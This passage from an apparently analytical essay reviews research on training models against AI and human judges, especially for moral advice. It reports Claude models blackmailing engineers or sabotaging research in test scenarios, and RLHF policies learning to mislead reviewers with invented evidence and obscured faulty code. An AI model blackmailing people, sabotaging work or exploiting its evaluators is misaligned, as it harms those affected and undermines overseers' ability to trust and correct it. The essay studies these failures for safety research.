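A further option is to test the policy in situations that differ from its training. Anthropic's later work shows how much this can matter. Some Claude models had blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional scenarios that tested their conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues first tried to fix this by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. The table gives the rate of misconduct on the original test:

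| Fine-tuning data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, after a judge removed bad conduct | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with fuller ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test almost eliminated misconduct on the test but did not reduce it on separate automated audits. Training on the advice data did improve the audit results, using about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without improving the model's behavior much. An audit loses its value in the same way if developers train on cases that resemble it.

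This work used self-judgment to prepare training data, not as a reward. To produce the advice data, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a user's dilemma, and a new instance of Claude rewrote the answer to better fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes values and gives reasons for them. Misconduct on the test was 1% with this rewriting and 19% without it. Each answer was rewritten only once, and there was no score to raise, so the policy had little opportunity to exploit the judge. The result supports using self-correction to prepare training data, but it does not test what happens when a policy trains against the same judgment for thousands of steps.

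Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the training examples by a reward model's score. This worked even less well than the filter that reduced misconduct to 15%. They believe the reward model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of what good conduct looked like in these scenarios. They also caution that their audits cover a limited set of failures and cannot rule out misconduct elsewhere.

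### People as the verifier

Human ratings were the standard for both the essays and the research plans, but human reviewers make mistakes too, and measuring those mistakes requires tasks with an answer key. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The reward for answers came from a model trained on human judgments, while programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest unit tests, which imitated the simple checks reviewers tend to run. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

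After training, reviewers approved more of the work, but correctness hardly changed. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that they accepted:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

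The trained policies supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a reviewer wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often.

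A later check of the code casts doubt on whether this training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model never received the passage each question was about. The policy received so little of it that about 87% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly. Since neither model could determine which answer was right, the policy could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

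Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The original decline therefore also depended on other details of the set-up. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human reviewers. In the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which could have affected those results too.

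Reviewers did accept more wrong answers after this training, and the critique does not change that finding. A policy can therefore learn to exploit human review through a reward that imitates it. However, the critique undermines the claim that standard training on human feedback has this effect by default. Approval rose while accuracy stayed flat, as in the GSM8K runs with a policy that had no room to improve. When the policy could learn to answer correctly, as in the corrected experiment, it did.

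### Choosing a stand-in

A developer learns more from a stand-in that differs from the training judge in a known way, because the difference suggests where a disagreement comes from:

| Stand-in | What differs from the training judge | What a disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the same judge | The conversation it has seen | Earlier exchanges swayed the judge |
| A stronger model with the same rubric | The model | The judge misapplied the rubric |
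| The same outside models without the rubric | The question they answer | The rubric leaves something out |
| Human reviewers | Knowledge, time and instructions | The judge is wrong, or the reviewers are |
| Separate audits | The situation | The training did not carry over |

Agreement is harder to interpret, because two verifiers may share a mistake. HealthBench and the training rubrics both scored answers mostly on what they contained, and the hurried reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study had some of the same weaknesses as the reward that imitated them. More time and access to sources would make human review harder to exploit, but too expensive to repeat throughout training, so Goel and colleagues used their experts only for the final comparison. A developer who does the same can learn whether training improved the policy, but not whether an earlier version was better than the final one.

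## What the evidence implies for judgments about values

Calling moral advice wrong can mean several things, whereas a sum is wrong if it differs from the correct total. The advice may depart from the written principles the model was supposed to follow, from what people would endorse if they knew more and thought longer, or from moral truth, if there is such a thing. A developer would have to look for each of these errors in a different way.

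### What would count as an error

Departures from written principles are the easiest to detect because a reader can compare the reply with the text. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) lists compliance with a written specification among the measures that improve as models become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. But principles can conflict or leave something out. A reply can satisfy every line of a rubric and still be bad, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with medical answers.

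A developer can estimate what people would endorse on reflection by giving reviewers more time, the relevant facts and the best case for the other side, then checking whether their opinions change. This shows the effect of some reflection, but not where further reflection would lead. Reviewers will also disagree with each other, and any argument strong enough to inform them may also mislead them.

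Moral truth can't be measured directly, but checking whether a judge's verdicts are consistent can reveal some errors. If a judge condemns a man's act and excuses a woman's, and the cases are otherwise identical, at least one verdict is wrong. The test does not show which one, and a judge that is consistently wrong passes it. If there are no moral truths, verdicts cannot be wrong in this sense, and only the other two standards remain.

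### The argument from missing answers

Shafayat and colleagues needed the correct answers to know that accuracy had peaked. If the same thing happened while a model trained on its own moral judgments, the developer would see the reward rise and might not notice the decline.

This argument is that a decline could go unnoticed, not that one will occur. Some failures, such as repetition or the stock reassurances of Bai and colleagues' assistant, are visible without an answer key, so the argument is strongest for replies that stay fluent and relevant while their content gets worse, like the solutions with ordinary mistakes that Wang's policies learned to write.

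Whether a decline should be expected at all is a separate matter. The closest theory comes from Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the approach behind Constitutional AI). A language model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Young assumes that true quality rises steadily, apart from noise, along one direction v\* in that space. A prompt containing written principles makes the model judge along another direction, v_c. Training on those judgments shifts the policy toward v_c, and a weaker KL penalty β allows a larger shift. For small shifts, if responses vary equally in every direction, the gain in true quality is proportional to

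(1/β) × (v_c · v\*)

The product v_c · v\* is positive when the two directions broadly agree, so a little training on the model's own verdicts helps even if those verdicts are imperfect. The gain is limited because the verdicts cannot reflect aspects of quality that the model does not represent. If the part it represents has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, then choosing between two responses using even the best principles gives an expected quality about 0.11 standard deviations lower than choosing by true quality.

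Young suggests that pretraining on human writing gives a model more moral knowledge than it ordinarily uses, and that written principles bring this knowledge out. Young presents no new experiments to test this hypothesis. The calculation used to argue that judging is better than generating also assumes that the principles pick out nearly the right direction, which is the claim in question.

In this model, quality never declines as long as the two directions agree. But Young acknowledges that the model fails for qualities such as assertiveness, where too much is as bad as too little. Suppose the firmness of a policy's refusals follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ideal firmness is 2, and quality is minus the squared distance from it. If the judge's score equals firmness, training moves the mean to 1/β and leaves the spread unchanged. Average quality rises from −5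 before training to −1 at 1/β = 2, then falls to −5 at 4 and −10 at 5, while the judge's score rises throughout. The overly harsh policy that Bai and colleagues described may be an example of this.

### A lie told out of kindness

A decline can also come from a bad argument. Suppose a woman's father lives in a care home. His mind is clear, but he often falls, and he keeps asking to go home. She asks a model whether she may tell him that his house has been sold, so that he stops asking. The model's written principles include respect for a competent adult's right to decide about his own life.

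The policy gives three kinds of reply. The sound reply advises her to tell him the truth, explain the danger and work out with him what is possible. The crude reply recommends the lie because it would save her trouble. The persuasive reply recommends it on grounds of compassion, explaining that carers sometimes go along with the false beliefs of people with dementia because each correction causes fresh grief, and that a gentle lie would spare her father the same distress. The explanation is reasonable, but her father does not have dementia. He can understand the truth and act on it, and the lie would take that choice away from him.

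Suppose the judge rewards warmth and detail without checking whether the comparison applies. It gives the sound reply 0.80, the crude one 0.10 and the persuasive one 0.95. With β = 0.1 and the reference policy reset each round, these invented scores have the following effect:

| Fully optimized rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
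| Sound replies | 60% | 87% | 60% | 25% | 7% |
| Persuasive replies | 2% | 13% | 40% | 75% | 93% |

The first round removes the crude replies, which is an improvement. Later rounds replace the sound replies with persuasive ones. Best-of-N without training would return a persuasive reply 15% of the time with eight samples and 87% with a hundred.

Without labels, the developer sees only the judge's average score. The other two rows require someone to decide that the lie is wrong. The lie clearly breaks the written principle. The father would not endorse it on reflection, and the daughter probably wouldn't either once someone pointed out the false comparison. But a moral theory that judges acts only by their consequences might permit a lie that nobody ever discovers, so a developer would have to argue for the label rather than look it up.

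### Which safeguards carry over

**Stopping early.** The best time to stop in the example is after one round, but the judge's score does not show this. In maths, a small set of labelled problems was enough to find the stopping point. A developer working on values could ask people to compare replies from several stages of training, but hurried reviewers might, like the judge, prefer the persuasive reply. Setting a limit on training in advance requires no labels and restricts the damage, though the limit may fall well before or after the best stopping point.

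**A few trusted examples** helped in several experiments, but their labels had to come from outside the judge. In a coding experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar, a policy trained against a frozen reward model lost 90% of its true reward, measured by running its programs, while the reward model's scores kept rising. When they refitted the reward model using a 10% stream of results from running the programs, the policy kept six times as much true reward as with the frozen model. It also did better than a policy whose reward model learned from a language-model judge on an equal budget.

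A moral verdict cannot be tested by running it. People can label cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as stealing from the father's savings, but a judge is least likely to get those wrong. Labels for contested cases would mostly record the labeller's opinion. Trusted examples can still correct the factual parts of a moral argument. One showing that advice about dementia does not apply to a lucid patient, for instance, could teach the judge to reject the persuasive reply.

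Having the judge commit to an answer before it reads any reply carries over to moral questions better than one might expect, because many moral verdicts are short enough to compare. A judge that first answered the daughter's question itself might well decide against the lie, and would then reject the persuasive reply however well it was written. But if the judge shared the policy's misconception, it would commit to the wrong verdict and approve the lie.

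Committing to a verdict first also has a drawback that matters less in maths, where an able judge can often reach the right answer alone. People often improve their moral views by hearing a consideration they had missed. Suppose the daughter had mentioned in passing that her father forgets every conversation within an hour. A reply that pointed this out might rightly change the verdict, but a judge that had already committed to one would mark the reply wrong.

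Judges from different model families made many of the same mistakes in maths and code, and they probably share moral blind spots too, since they learned from much of the same text. Disagreement within a panel of judges is still useful because it shows which cases people should examine. Young also suggests combining several sets of principles to limit the influence of a flaw in any one.

**Pessimistic selection.** Without a standard of true quality, nobody can calculate how strictly Huang and colleagues' method should limit selection. A developer can still choose a cautious limit and accept a smaller gain. Penalizing unfamiliar replies has a different drawback, because it favours conventional opinion. The case for women's suffrage would have been unfamiliar to a model trained on eighteenth-century text.

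**Small training sets** are easy to adopt because they require no moral standard. They prevented collapse when the reward was a model's agreement with itself or its confidence, but they did not prevent inflated approval when a judge read the policy's reasoning. A small set would therefore not stop persuasive replies from becoming more common.

### Is checking values easier than acting on them?

Having a model judge its own conduct is most promising if recognizing good conduct is easier than producing it. Davidson and colleagues measured this kind of advantage for facts. The best-known dispute over whether evaluating is generally easier than producing is about research and engineering, so its arguments apply to values only by analogy.

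In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the principle. He pointed out that spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play well, and that buyers can compare phones they could not build. He also cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. He estimated that each paper took over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review.

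That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 63% of the time, and two committees can also agree on a mistake. Leike acknowledged that evaluation may be much harder when someone has designed the work to deceive, or when evaluators cannot test it in the real world. Evaluators often cannot test moral advice this way, because its consequences may take years to appear and people may still disagree about whether they were good.

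The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took a similar position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that people could not check an advanced AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano replied that verification is far easier than generation in almost every area of research and development. But he agreed that there is probably no reward function that people would want an arbitrarily capable AI to optimize as hard as possible, and he was most hopeful about rewards that become smarter along with the policy. These views are consistent because a judge can be useful for ordinary work and still fail under heavy optimization.

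John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that the principle comes from problems people already know how to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. A commenter replies that a customer can ask for a program that obviously stops and reject anything unclear.

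A moral judge could follow the same policy and reject any argument it cannot easily check. It would then give no verdict on many hard dilemmas, which may be acceptable. But the persuasive reply to the daughter looks easy to check, so the judge would not reject it on those grounds. A related difficulty, raised in the discussion under Wentworth's post, is that a flaw is often easy to confirm once someone points it out, but confirming that no flaws remain is much harder. Almost any judge would see the problem if a critic mentioned that the father does not have dementia. A second model that looks for such flaws could therefore help, as long as it does not miss the same ones as the judge.

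In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that people delegate badly because they do not fully understand what they want or know what to pay attention to. A commenter on the essay applies this to values by imagining a mathematical proof that a certain fridge best serves his own long-term values. He could not verify it, because he does not understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct.

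There is another reason to doubt that judging moral advice is easier than writing it. The policy needs only one good reply, and in the father's case an honest one is not hard to write, but the judge has to assess every reply that a search finds, including the best argument for lying. Judging may therefore be easier for a typical reply but harder for the replies that optimization selects.

The more recent contributions mostly concern *fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that research agents can produce systematic, undetected errors on such tasks even without trying to sabotage the work, because human judgment of these tasks is systematically flawed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more optimistic than before and reported large improvements in automated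 audits of models' behaviour. But he wrote that his field had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. Once people can no longer understand what a model is doing, he expects training to resemble improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Developers may already face a mild version of that problem with values, because they can read every reply and still be unsure which is right.

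### Reasons to expect more or less danger

The evidence points both ways, and in each case applying it to values takes a further step:

| Consideration | What researchers observed | Further step to values |
|---|---|---|
| Models know common moral opinion | Crowdworkers preferred an assistant trained partly on AI judgments of harm | This knowledge extends to hard or new cases |
| Light optimization may be enough | A single rewrite of the training data greatly reduced misconduct on a test | Developers can stop there |
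| Flagrant errors are visible | Researchers found harsh and formulaic replies by reading them | Readers also notice subtler errors |
| Judges share errors | Judges from several families accepted the same wrong answers in maths and code | They share moral errors too |
| Policies learn to persuade | Reviewers accepted more wrong answers after training | Wrong moral verdicts can win approval the same way |
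| Training changes the judge | Judges that shared the policy's weights became less accurate or more lenient | A model's moral standards can drift |

The main reason to expect less danger is what models already know. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers it a close call whether he would prefer the values that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, would reach through idealized reflection or those of a typical person. This is one researcher's opinion of one model, but if a policy does start with good values, it needs less correction. Young expects self-judgment to work best on distinctions that are common in pretraining text, such as harmful versus harmless, and to fail on new dilemmas or the norms of particular cultures. A developer could therefore use self-judgment for familiar cases and ask people about the rest.

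A judge can go wrong even when no one writes deceptively. Reddy M and Karmakar instructed a language model to make code more convincing, but this did not raise the judge's scores. When they instead selected from honestly written programs, they produced gaps of 0.53 between the judge's score and the true one. Their negative result may not apply to moral arguments, which give a writer more room to persuade than code does. The danger from selection probably does apply, because a policy can produce the argument about dementia by an honest mistake, and selection will still favour it.

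Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes current models' misbehaviour mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, and finds that methods such as character training have not overcome it. This diagnosis is informed but does not rest on a controlled comparison. Drift could make such grading worse over repeated rounds. Young notes that training may change which direction a set of principles activates, so grading against the same text could come to reward different conduct. Reviewers whom a developer relies on to detect the drift might also read many persuasive replies and shift their opinions in the same direction, making the drift harder for them to notice.

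Researchers could test part of this directly by inventing a society with a moral code and a set of rulings on hard cases. The policy and the judge would see only the code's general principles, and the policy would train on the judge's verdicts. If the judge's approval rose while the policy's agreement with the hidden rulings fell, the policy's moral judgment would have measurably declined, at least by the standard of written principles.
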